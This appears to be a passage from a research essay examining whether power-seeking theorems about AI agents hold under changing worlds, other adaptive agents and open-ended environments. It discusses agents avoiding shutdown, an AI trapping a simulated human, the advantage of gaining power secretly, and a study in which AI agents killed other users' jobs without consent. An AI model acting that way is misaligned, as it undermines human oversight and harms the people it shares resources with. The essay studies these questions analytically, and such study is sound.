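The standard repair is to include the time step in the state. "In R1" becomes "in R1 at step 7", and the rules are constant again because step 7 occurs only once. Pardo and colleagues describe the result as a stack of ordinary MDPs, one for each step, in which every action takes the agent to the next layer. This is mathematically sound, but the power-seeking theorems imply much less about the resulting model.

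The result on shutdown concerns the state or cycle in which an agent finally settles. If each state includes the time and the clock runs forever, the agent never returns to any state, so there are no cycles to compare. Shutdown is no longer a terminal state either, because "shut down at step 7" leads to "shut down at step 8". The number of states also becomes infinite, and the proofs cover only finite numbers of states.

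Adding a time limit does little to restore the power-seeking result. In Pardo and colleagues' stack, every path leads to the same end state once time runs out. An agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited future therefore gets the same average whatever it does, and has no reason to avoid shutdown. Freezing the world at the last step, so that different paths end in different permanent states, would restore the result, but only by assuming that the world stops changing.

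The first of the 2021 results holds at every discount rate. It doesn't need cycles and can still hold with a finite clock. But it requires a match between the two sets of options at every date, and changes in the world can easily break that match.

Including the time in each state also changes what counts as a goal. A reward function over dated states can value R1 on Monday and shutdown on Tuesday, and most reshufflings of rewards across dated states vary with the date in this way. Suppose that in the eight-state example the passage between R1 and R2 closes at step 10, while the left-hand room stays the same. If goals ignore dates and the agent maximises average reward, most goals still favour the right, because the agent can move to whichever of R1 and R2 it prefers before the passage closes. If instead every dated state has its own independent reward and the game runs long past step 10,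 nearly every goal favours the left, where the agent can still move into L2 whenever that earns more reward. We therefore have to specify the set of goals before asking what "most goals" favour.

Some kinds of change leave the cycles intact. If the rules depend only on the season, the modeller can add the season to the state instead of the date, and the list stays finite. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a random version, in which the environment switches among several modes and spends a fixed share of its time in each over the long run. The swap argument works here if the agent can remain in R1 in every mode. Swapping the reward for being shut down in each mode with the reward for being in R1 in the same mode pairs every goal that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on. So the theorem can handle change that repeats,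 but it needs some further assumption to handle change that accumulates, such as hardware wearing out.

### Option value in economics

Economists studied the value of keeping options open long before the power-seeking theorems. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) analysed irreversible choices whose future benefits are uncertain. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

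Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again next period. Development is permanent. Before the second decision, the planner learns θ, which stands for everything that determines the future benefits B. The option value of preserving the land now is

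E[ max( B(preserve, θ), B(develop, θ) ) ] − max( E[B(preserve, θ)], E[B(develop, θ)] ).

The first term is the planner's expected benefit if it chooses after learning θ, and the second is its expected benefit if it chooses using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because taking the larger benefit for each θ and then averaging gives at least as much as the larger of the two averages.

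Suppose development will be worth 5 next period, and the intact forest will be worth either 8 or 0 with equal probability. The forest is worth 4 on average, so a planner who uses averages will develop immediately if that brings any net benefit this period. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 8 and develop it for 5 if not, which gives 6.5 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 1.5, and developing now is right only if it brings more than that this period. Henry concluded that using averages leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the matching rule for a firm, which should commit to a project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

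Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the planner learns something. In the 2021 theorems, by contrast, the agent knows its goal and its world from the start. It avoids shutdown because it already prefers something else, and only the observer is uncertain about what it wants.

POWER and option value are still closely related mathematically. Suppose an agent learns whether it prefers R1 or R2 only after entering the right-hand room. If it can still move between them, it expects a reward of 2/3 per step, which is the POWER of R1. If it had to choose between them in advance, it would expect 1/2. The difference of 1/6 is an option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. So although POWER is a poor guide to what an agent with a known goal will do, as the one-way street showed, it is a much better guide for an agent that doesn't yet know what will be valuable to it.

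### When better information makes an agent keep less in reserve

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares agents that face the same uncertainty but will learn different amounts before their second decision. When a choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, agents that will learn more keep more options open. Similarly, a planner who can pave farmland in stages paves less land in the first stage the more they will learn before the second.

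In Epstein's savings example, by contrast, better information has opposing effects on saving. A consumer divides wealth over three periods, and can invest whatever remains after the second period at an uncertain return. Consumption is irreversible, so saving keeps options open. Better information about the return gives the consumer a reason to save more to take advantage of it. But the consumer can also use the same savings better, and so can afford to save less.

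Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose an extra unit is worth c^(−α) to someone who already consumes c, so a higher α means faster diminishing returns. The table shows the share of wealth saved in the first period if savings earn nothing at first, the later investment is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter, and the consumer cares equally about all three periods.

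| α | Saved if the consumer learns nothing in advance | Saved if the consumer learns the return before investing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The differences are small, but at α = 2 expecting better information makes the consumer keep less in reserve. This complicates the informal case for instrumental convergence, in which money is the standard example of something useful for almost any goal. Money is useful to all three consumers, but we can't predict from this alone whether they will hold more of it when the future is less predictable.

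Economists disagree about how much such exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the usual effect holds widely and that the real exceptions are special cases, probably without much practical importance. They also point out that the smallest investment is not always the most flexible choice, so some apparent exceptions come from measuring flexibility badly. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, and holds when information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. Salanié and Treich, in *Option Value and Flexibility*, are less optimistic. They prove that the direction of the effect is generally ambiguous and identify the models in which it is not. Anyone using option value to prove a general power-seeking theorem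 would have to stay within those models or prove their own version of the condition.

### When options disappear during the wait

In all these models, options are still available when the agent returns to them, but in practice they may not be. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether.

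Suppose an agent can take a payoff of 0.6 now, or wait one step and take the better of two payoffs drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If both payoffs are sure to survive, waiting is worth 2/3. Now let each one vanish with probability q, independently of the other. Both survive with probability (1 − q)², and the better one then averages 2/3. Exactly one survives with probability 2q(1 − q), and it averages 1/2. Waiting is therefore worth

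(1 − q)² × 2/3 + 2q(1 − q) × 1/2 = (1 − q)(2 + q)/3.

This is greater than 0.6 only while q is below about 17%. If the wait lasts ten steps instead of one, the limit on each payoff's chance of vanishing falls to 1.9% per step. Discounting lowers the limit further. At γ = 0.9, a one-step wait is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 even if nothing can vanish, so any risk of loss makes taking the 0.6 better.

Waiting is safer in a world with more than two payoffs, but how much safer depends on whether the payoffs disappear separately or all at once.

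| Payoffs to wait for | Highest q at which waiting pays, if each vanishes separately | Highest q at which waiting pays, if all vanish together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 28% |
| 10 | 79% | 34% |

If options are lost separately, an agent with enough of them can tolerate almost any q, because something good will probably survive. If a single event can remove them all, no number of options raises the limit on q above 40%. Turner and colleagues' conjecture that more complex environments strengthen the incentive to seek power is therefore more likely to hold when options are lost separately than when they are lost together, as they are in a shutdown.

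An approaching deadline can also make caution a mistake. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a driver stuck in a queue of cars can wait, which moves the car forward with probability 50%, or overtake, which succeeds with probability 80% but causes a fatal collision with probability 10%. Suppose the driver needs to advance one place to reach the exit. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time, against 50% for waiting. The driver values survival only as a means of reaching the exit, so survival is worth less when little time is left.

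Instability can make an agent less inclined to wait, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent harmless. If a chance to gain power is about to vanish, the agent has a reason to take it immediately. An agent may also try to control whatever threatens its options. In the example with two payoffs, when q is above 17%, an agent that can't protect the payoffs will settle for 0.6. If it could make them safe, it would expect 2/3, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.067 for that protection.

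### When what is valuable keeps changing

Change in what is worth having, by contrast, favors keeping options open. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant that at first knows only a probability distribution over the goals it might be given. At a random time, a person tells it the true goal, and from then on it acts optimally for that goal. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who benefits from waiting near many likely customers.

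They prove that the assistant's expected value is the average reward it collects before it learns the goal, plus γ^(t+1) times the POWER of the state it is in at that time. If all states have the same average reward, only the second term matters, so the assistant should seek as much POWER as possible. On the one-way street, a driver still waiting for instructions should therefore stay at the first place, although most drivers who already know their goal should leave it.

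If the assistant has the same probability p of learning its goal at every step, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP in which state s has the reward

(1 − p) × E[r(s)] + p × E[V(s, γ, r)],

and the discount rate is (1 − p)γ. The higher p is, the more the assistant gains from being ready for many goals. If p is zero, readiness is worth nothing, and the assistant maximises the average reward.

It matters that the goal arrives only once in this model and that the assistant can't affect when. The one-way street would be a bad place to work for a driver who expects a series of different instructions, since following the first would rule out some of the later ones. When goals change repeatedly, an agent needs options that it can use and then recover. Turner and colleagues also warn that if an assistant could prevent people from correcting it, it might use its POWER to do so and pursue its present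 objective.

Repeated change can make shutdown the best choice for far fewer goals. Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a room with two states, and can move freely between those two states at every step. If each of the three states has a fixed reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for one goal in three. Now suppose all three rewards are redrawn at every step, and the agent knows them in advance. Over ten steps, shutdown gives the higher total for only about 8% of goals, because its rewards add up to about 5 on average, while the agent in the room can collect the better of two rewards at each step, for an average total of about 6.7.

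The best means to a final goal can change even when the goal doesn't. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may find that steel is the best material one year and recycled wire the next. If the best material changes often, a steel mill becomes less useful to the agent and money becomes more useful. This strengthens the part of Bostrom's thesis that concerns general-purpose resources, but it doesn't establish how much of them the agent will want.

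### How much change a theorem could allow

The two kinds of change can be put into one small model. There are two sites, whose payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At each step there is a probability c that both payoffs are redrawn. A committed agent picks the better site at the start and has to stay there. A free agent can move to the better site at every step, but at each step there is a probability h that this freedom ends for good, after one last move. With ρ = (1 − γ)/γ as a measure of impatience, the free agent's average advantage per step is

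1/6 × c/(c + ρ) × ρ/(h + ρ).

If payoffs never change, c is zero and freedom to move is worth nothing, because an agent that knows its goal will already be at the better site. At γ = 0.9 and c = 10%, freedom is worth about 0.079 per step if it lasts forever, and about 0.042 if h is also 10%. More frequent changes in value strengthen the incentive to stay flexible, and more frequent losses of options weaken it. New options could offset those losses, but there is no way to count them.

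As γ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0, and the advantage disappears whenever h is above zero. A very patient agent puts almost all the weight on the distant future, by which time its freedom will almost certainly have ended.

The same problem affects the 2021 result on shutdown, which is about agents with γ = 1. Suppose that in every state except shutdown, the agent has at least a 1% chance per step of being permanently destroyed, whatever it does, and that destruction leads to the same terminal state as shutdown. The agent is then certain to end up there eventually. Because this is the only final state, all policies have the same average reward, and the agent has no reason to resist shutdown. The theorem's prediction therefore fails even if the constant risk is tiny.

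There are at least two ways to restore the incentive to keep options open. A theorem could keep γ below 1 and assume that the risk of loss per step is small compared with 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a 0.1% risk would reduce the incentive only slightly, while a 10% risk would leave very little of it. Or a theorem could keep γ = 1 and assume that the risks shrink fast enough for their sum over all future steps to be finite. For example, if the risk of destruction starts at 10% and halves at every step, the agent has about an 81% chance of surviving forever. Under a constant 1% risk, it has about a 37% chance of surviving even 100 steps.

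To explain why an agent with a known goal keeps its options open after reaching its favourite state, either version would also need what is valuable to change at some minimum rate. Both versions treat the rate of loss as something the agent can't influence, but a real agent might lower it by making backups, or raise it by alarming people who can switch it off.

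## Does gaining power pay among other agents who adapt?

Gaining power can change the threats to an agent's options when those threats come from others who watch and respond. For example, making backups doesn't make a storm more likely to hit an agent, but people who notice the backups may decide to switch the agent off. This effect makes POWER harder to define and can reverse the conclusion that more options are better.

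### One position, three values

POWER averages the best value an agent could get from a state. A lone agent in an MDP has exactly one best value for each goal, but when there are other agents, the best value depends on what they do.

The game of chicken is a simple example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff and the second is driver 2's.

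| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Chicken has three. In the first, driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 4. In the second, the roles are reversed and driver 1 gets only 1. In the third, called a mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/2. Swerving then has an average payoff of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going straight has an average payoff of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so neither driver has a reason to change, and they crash one time in four.

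Driver 1's position is therefore worth 4, 1 or 2, and the rules don't determine which. Averaging over goals doesn't determine the value either, because the game for each goal may have several equilibria.

A small difference between the players may determine which one backs down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005), in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, notes that a tiny asymmetry in the payoffs can lead both sides to expect that the one with more to gain will stand firm. Copies of one AI model may not have even a small difference between them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. When each agent's prompt included a different number,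 the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine prompts included the same number, it fell to 5.12. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to choose different actions.

### When one agent's gain must be another's loss

Stavrianos (2021), supervised by Turner, removed the ambiguity in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* by fixing everyone's strategies in advance. Each player has a goal drawn from a known distribution. A player's POWER is the best expected reward that player could get while the others keep to their strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals.

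The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Write σ for the list of everyone's strategies. Then

POWER₁(σ) + POWER₂(σ) + … ≥ c,

and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Each player could do at least as well as they actually do under σ, and what they actually get adds up to c. The total exceeds c only if some player could do better by changing strategy, which means that σ is not an equilibrium.

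For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, each player has a POWER of 1, because the first wins every time and the second could do so by switching to tails. Their total POWER is then 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2, so the total is 1.

POWER becomes scarce as players improve, because they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit. One commenter found it odd that total POWER should be highest when everyone plays badly. Another replied that the formal result captures a real effect of better play. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means total POWER doesn't measure how well a group is doing.

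Stavrianos suggested that gaining POWER tends to come at others' expense in games more generally, though Stavrianos and Turner described this as a conjecture. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021) followed it up by looking for a scale from completely opposed goals to identical ones, but did not establish how a game's place on that scale relates to the scarcity of POWER. The constant-sum theorem depends largely on its assumption, since any reward that one player gains in a constant-sum game must come from somebody else. It also does not show that most goals favour gaining POWER.

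### A human who stands still

In the series *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) deal with the ambiguity by letting a simulated human learn before the AI does. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed. The human first learns the best policy for each of many goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze these policies and let the AI find its best response to each one, for many goals of its own. They compute the average value that each agent gets from each starting position.

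The AI's number is POWER in the original sense, because the frozen human is effectively part of the environment. The human's number measures how well policies learned without a capable AI perform when one is present, not the best the human could do.

The first experiments place a human and an AI on a three-by-three grid. They can share a square, so there are 81 joint states. When the two always have the same goal, their POWER is identical in every state. The human's POWER is slightly higher in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI pursues their shared goal more effectively.

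When the human and the AI have unrelated goals, the correlation between their POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5, so states that give one more POWER tend to give the other less. The human has the least POWER when the AI is in the centre, where the AI has the most options. The human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER.

Harris and Suo also tried a mixture, in which the agents share a goal with probability β and otherwise have unrelated goals. This makes β the correlation between their goals. In every state,

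POWER at β = β × (POWER with the same goal) + (1 − β) × (POWER with unrelated goals).

The correlation between the agents' POWER rises to zero when β is about 0.2. On this grid, the AI's goals must be somewhat similar to the human's before their interests in power stop conflicting. The 0.2 value depends on how one mixes the goals. Harris and Suo warn that correlation would be a poor measure of alignment in practice, because the AI's best outcomes could be the human's worst even if their goals correlate well overall.

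Agents with unrelated goals conflict on this grid, even though they can walk through each other, because each agent's rewards depend on both positions. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own square, its POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation across the 81 states would be exactly zero. The conflict therefore requires goals that concern something both agents affect. Many real goals are like this, such as goals about how to use a piece of land, but the experiment assumes such goals from the start.

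The next experiments use a maze of 31 squares, which gives 961 joint states, or 930 if the agents can't share a square and so can block each other. The goals are again unrelated. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Discount rate | Agents can overlap | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

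Blocking reduces conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose POWER when they are next to each other, so both benefit from staying apart. It increases conflict between far-sighted agents. In the maze, the AI's POWER is highest when the human is inside the dead-end corridor and the AI is two steps from sealing the exit. This advantage appeared rather abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. The result is some of the clearest computational support for Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal agents gain at others' expense.

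But the human keeps entering the corridor because its policies were formed when nobody would trap it there. A human who could learn would stay out or wait near the exit, making the AI's position less valuable. In replies to readers, Harris and Suo conceded that the model offers little insight into a chess game between equals or agents who are unsure what the other will do. They consider it useful for the limiting case of an AI that learns far faster than people, but less useful for the period before that. They also describe their findings as examples, not as a systematic study.

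### When giving up an option pays

A lone agent can ignore any option it doesn't want, so an extra option never makes it worse off. This isn't true among agents who respond to one another. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this and can hold out for more than the buyer's offer of $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. A higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the buyer would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale must accept it.

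The same tactic works in chicken. If driver 1 visibly throws away the steering wheel, driver 2 can swerve and get 1 or go straight and get 0. Driver 2 swerves, and driver 1 gets 4, twice as much as in the mixed equilibrium. Giving up the option helps only because driver 2 knows about it. If driver 2 doesn't see driver 1 throw the wheel away and still swerves half the time, driver 1 gets 4 × 1/2 = 2, the same as in the mixed equilibrium.

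Now suppose both drivers decide at the same time whether to throw away their wheels, and play the mixed equilibrium if neither does. If each throws away the wheel with probability x, the expected payoff is 4(1 − x) from throwing it away and x + 2(1 − x) from keeping it. These are equal when x is 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff falls from 2 to 4/3, and the chance of a crash rises from 25% to about 47%. The option to bind themselves makes both drivers worse off, although either would gain from being the only one to have it.

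A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that the ability to bind oneself is also a kind of power. That seems right, but then we can't measure power by counting the actions an agent still has. Stavrianos's definition doesn't capture the benefit of doing so either, because it holds driver 2's strategy fixed while driver 1's options change. In the discussion of that work, Turner agreed that a driver who will tear off the wheel has a kind of power over the other, but left the problem out of scope because he and Stavrianos wanted to understand competition over resources. An AI agent might be able to make such commitments visible more easily than a person can, if its overseers can inspect its program.

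### Retaliation, coalitions and trade

The payoffs in chicken can also describe two countries that dispute a territory, with "go straight" meaning "mobilise the army". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers a country that can commit to mobilising with probability r if the other mobilises, and not mobilising otherwise. The other country then expects a payoff of 4(1 − r) from mobilising and 3 from restraint, so a 25% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

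Repeated dealings can also discourage a grab for power. If both countries refrain, each gets 3 in every round. A country that mobilises gets 4 once, but suppose the two then return to the mixed equilibrium, worth 2 per round, for good. Suppose also that the surprise attack has a probability s of permanently disabling the rival, after which the attacker gets 4 in every round. Restraint is at least as good when

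γ(1 − s) ≥ 1/2.

If the attack can't disable the rival, restraint is worthwhile for any country with γ of at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, it is worthwhile as long as s is below about 44%. Patience therefore favours restraint while the rival can still retaliate, and favours attack once a single attack is likely enough to disable it. The frozen human in the maze can't retaliate, which is one reason the far-sighted AI's patience leads to trapping.

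Agents still have an incentive to survive and to hold resources under deterrence. The Academy stresses that retaliatory weapons deter an attack only if they can survive it, so each side has a reason to protect its own means of retaliation and, if it can, to destroy the other's.

With three or more agents, the others can also unite against whichever agent becomes strongest. Suppose A, B and C each try to eliminate the other two. An agent's strength is the average number of successful attacks it makes per day, which is 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. Each agent does best to attack its stronger opponent first, because it would rather face the weaker one in the final duel.

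| A's strength | Who attacks A first | A's chance of being the survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | B | 35% |
| 0.9 | B and C | 26% |
| 2 | B and C | 48% |
| 5 | B and C | 72% |

When A overtakes B, C switches from attacking B to attacking A. A then needs a strength of about 1.25, more than one and a half times B's, to get back to its earlier 35% chance. If A could grow from 0.7 to 0.9 secretly, so that C still attacked B, its chance would rise to 41%. When rivals adapt, gaining power openly can therefore hurt an agent even if gaining it secretly would help. Adaptive rivals also offer little protection against an agent that can gain an overwhelming lead in one step. This fits the view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that convergence predicts little in a world of many powers and more when near-absolute power is within reach.

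Trade can also make an agent worse off for having the power to take things. Suppose a partner can spend 2 to produce goods worth 6, which the two split equally. The partner makes a profit of 1, and the agent gets 3. If the agent becomes strong enough to seize everything, the partner expects to lose 2 and so produces nothing, and the agent loses the 3 it would have received. In a long relationship the partner may still produce, since an agent with γ above 1/2 prefers 3 in every round to 6 once. But this protects the partner only while the agent needs the partner to make the goods. An agent that could make them itself for the same 2 would lose nothing by driving the partner away, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent likewise trades only while trade brings in more than taking.

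*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a penalty to agents' objectives for the power that others hold, which gives them a direct reason to limit that power. An agent's payoff then depends on the strategies themselves as well as on what happens, so the standard proof that games have equilibria no longer applies. The paper proves in another way that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, however large the penalty. The proof doesn't show that there is only one equilibrium, so it doesn't give POWER a unique value.

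A power-seeking theorem for a world where other agents adapt would need a bound on how strongly they respond to the agent's gains. If they can't observe those gains or can't react in time, the proof can treat their behaviour as fixed and use the single-agent results. Otherwise it has to show that, for most goals and in whichever equilibrium the agents reach, the agent gains more from its new options than it loses from the others' reactions.

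### AI agents that share a budget

Current AI agents don't necessarily behave like the players in these games. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users' requests compete for one resource. They compared a single agent that serves everyone (a coordinator) with teams in which each user has a separate agent.

In one environment, between four and sixteen researchers share an overnight budget that is too small to run all their AI jobs. Agents can start jobs and shrink or kill one another's. A perfect plan would score 100%. With Claude Opus 5, coordinators scored 64%, teams whose agents could exchange messages scored 30%, and teams whose agents could not communicate scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

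Besides the struggle for the budget, another problem was that many agents did nothing at all. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. Having more competitors did not make these agents rush to secure resources for their users.

Some agents did take resources from others. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. (Sonnet 5 also judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.) The scenarios gave every model the same kind of opportunity, so much of the difference must come from the models, and a theorem about the environment alone couldn't predict it. Runs with such takeovers usually had higher group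 scores than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because at least one agent was setting priorities. The group score doesn't show whether the takeovers helped the users whose agents carried them out.

Putting one agent in charge helped in some settings but not others. In the budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the Claude teams. Every version of the lead, including one that could only give advice, improved results at every team size. In another environment, agents jointly placed a food order or booked a trip, and often committed to it before reading a message with another user's request. Allowing only a lead to complete the order made little difference when the failed cases were rerun. Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of these reruns, against 46% without the change. Preventing any agent from completing the order until it had read its messages raised this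 to 73%.

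## Can options be counted when new ones keep appearing?

A model with adaptive rivals or changing rules can still have a complete list of states. The proofs by Turner and colleagues need such a list because they compare two actions by matching the states reachable after one with those reachable after the other. The result can depend on how the modeller draws up the list.

Suppose going left leads to a room with a lit lamp, and going right leads to a choice of two other outcomes. If the three outcomes have independent random rewards from the same distribution, the best one is on the right for two-thirds of goals. Now suppose the agent can make the lamp red, green or blue, and the modeller lists each colour as a separate outcome with its own independent reward. The best of the five outcomes is then on the right for only two-fifths of goals, so most goals now favour going left, though the rooms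 are the same.

The longer list changes the answer because it brings in goals that care about the lamp's colour. For a goal that ignores colour, the three versions are still one outcome. If a share β of goals ignores it, the share that favours the right is

2/3 × β + 2/5 × (1 − β),

which is above one-half when β is above 3/8. We therefore can't say what most goals favour until we know which differences goals respond to.

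### The unread blog

A commenter, Ofer, raised this problem with Turner in an online exchange. Ofer imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, so the map of states becomes a tree that keeps branching in the same way everywhere. With independent rewards, every state then has the same POWER, because the same kind of tree lies ahead of each. Adding a clock to the state has a weaker effect, since it keeps the agent from returning to an earlier state but still lets different paths meet.

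For example, suppose an agent first accepts or avoids shutdown, and then makes three button presses, choosing between two buttons each time. The presses lead to one of eight outcomes if it stayed on, but have no effect if it shut down, so shutdown has only one outcome. With independent rewards, eight-ninths of goals favour staying on. If a log records the presses in both cases, shutdown also leads to eight states, one for each possible record, and only half of goals favour staying on.

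Turner objected that such a log would have to be supernatural, since it would keep recording an agent's choices after the agent was destroyed, which an ordinary security camera couldn't do. Ofer replied that the agent might instead keep running while its robot body sat in a closed box. Its choices could still leave a record, even though it had lost nearly all its influence over the world.

The two agreed on much of the mathematics. Turner accepted that convergence disappears when goals can depend freely on the full record, but argued that the goals people give AI systems have more structure. In the button example, goals that ignore the log still favour staying on in eight cases out of nine. Ofer accepted that POWER generally tracks an agent's influence over the world in problems where the agent can lose that influence. Ofer also suggested weighting goals by how likely we are to encounter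 an AI system that pursues them.

### Do the agent's inputs and outputs fix the states?

Turner also denied that modellers can choose the list of states freely. A designer decides what data an agent receives and what commands it can send, and these decisions, together with how the world responds, determine the states. In Pac-Man, for example, the agent's inputs don't distinguish an astronomical number of endings after it is eaten. Turner therefore rejected as false the claim that being eaten leads to that many endings, which would make most goals favour dying.

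Another commenter replied that the designer's choice of inputs is itself subjective. Suppose the agent in a crude version of Pac-Man receives only the inputs "start", "eaten" and "safe". Each action then leads to a single outcome, so staying alive has no advantage in the count. Turner never claimed there is only one way to design an agent, so this doesn't refute him. Once we know how a particular system represents its inputs and outputs, we don't have to guess which list to use.

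The answer is less convincing for an agent that can add to its own inputs. Suppose a robot's camera shows only brightness, so the red, green and blue lamps look the same. By Turner's rule, the left-hand room then has one outcome, and most goals favour the right-hand room. If the robot installs a colour camera, the left-hand room has three outcomes and most goals favour it, though the lamps and the robot's goal are the same as before. Learning a new concept could have the same effect if it lets the robot sort familiar images more finely.

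Tools create another difficulty, because Turner's argument assumes that the agent's next observation depends only on its present observation and action. A robot in front of a locked door may see the same image whether or not it has a key in its bag. To predict whether the door will open, the modeller must include something about the robot's past. Including the entire past would always work, but it would bring back the problem of the unread blog.

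Turner's answer therefore suits a system with fixed inputs that fully describe its task. An agent that builds sensors and tools needs a list that can change with what it builds, but the theorems don't provide a way to compare counts from different lists.

### What makes a world open-ended

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes open-ended systems as ones that allow true novelty and surprise, with a practically unbounded range of possible actions and observations. An environment can be very complicated without meeting this description.

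Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs or game strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is a later artifact T′ that is harder to predict:

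E[ ℓ(t, T′) ] > E[ ℓ(t, T) ].

It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction:

E[ ℓ(t′, T) ] < E[ ℓ(t, T) ] whenever t < t′ < T.

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

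Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is watching it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse that can't understand them or an alien who already knows them. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

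By this definition, a system can be open-ended even if its world has a complete list of states. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned to beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it keeps finding strategies that surprise experts and teach them something. The rules of Go determine every legal position in advance. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the game is an ordinary MDP, although its list of states is far too long to write out.

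*A Matter of Time* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is strongly open-ended only if it changes the effective rules that determine which states it can reach. A system with fixed rules may follow many different paths, but only within the space of possibilities those rules define. The theorems assume a fixed transition function, which excludes strong open-endedness in this sense.

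Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They instead consider the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards for which this minimum, averaged over the steps so far, grows in proportion to time.

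A long list of actions doesn't meet this condition. With a million actions, the agent never needs more than about 20 bits, which is enough to identify any one of them. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an infinite list can also fail to meet it. If the actions' average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the information the agent needs grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps, so after a million steps it is at most about 20 bits.

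Their open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. The values are fixed but unknown, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on, so the agent has to learn which ones they are. Learning one switch's exact value adds about 0.08 to the agent's expected reward, and there are always more switches to learn about.

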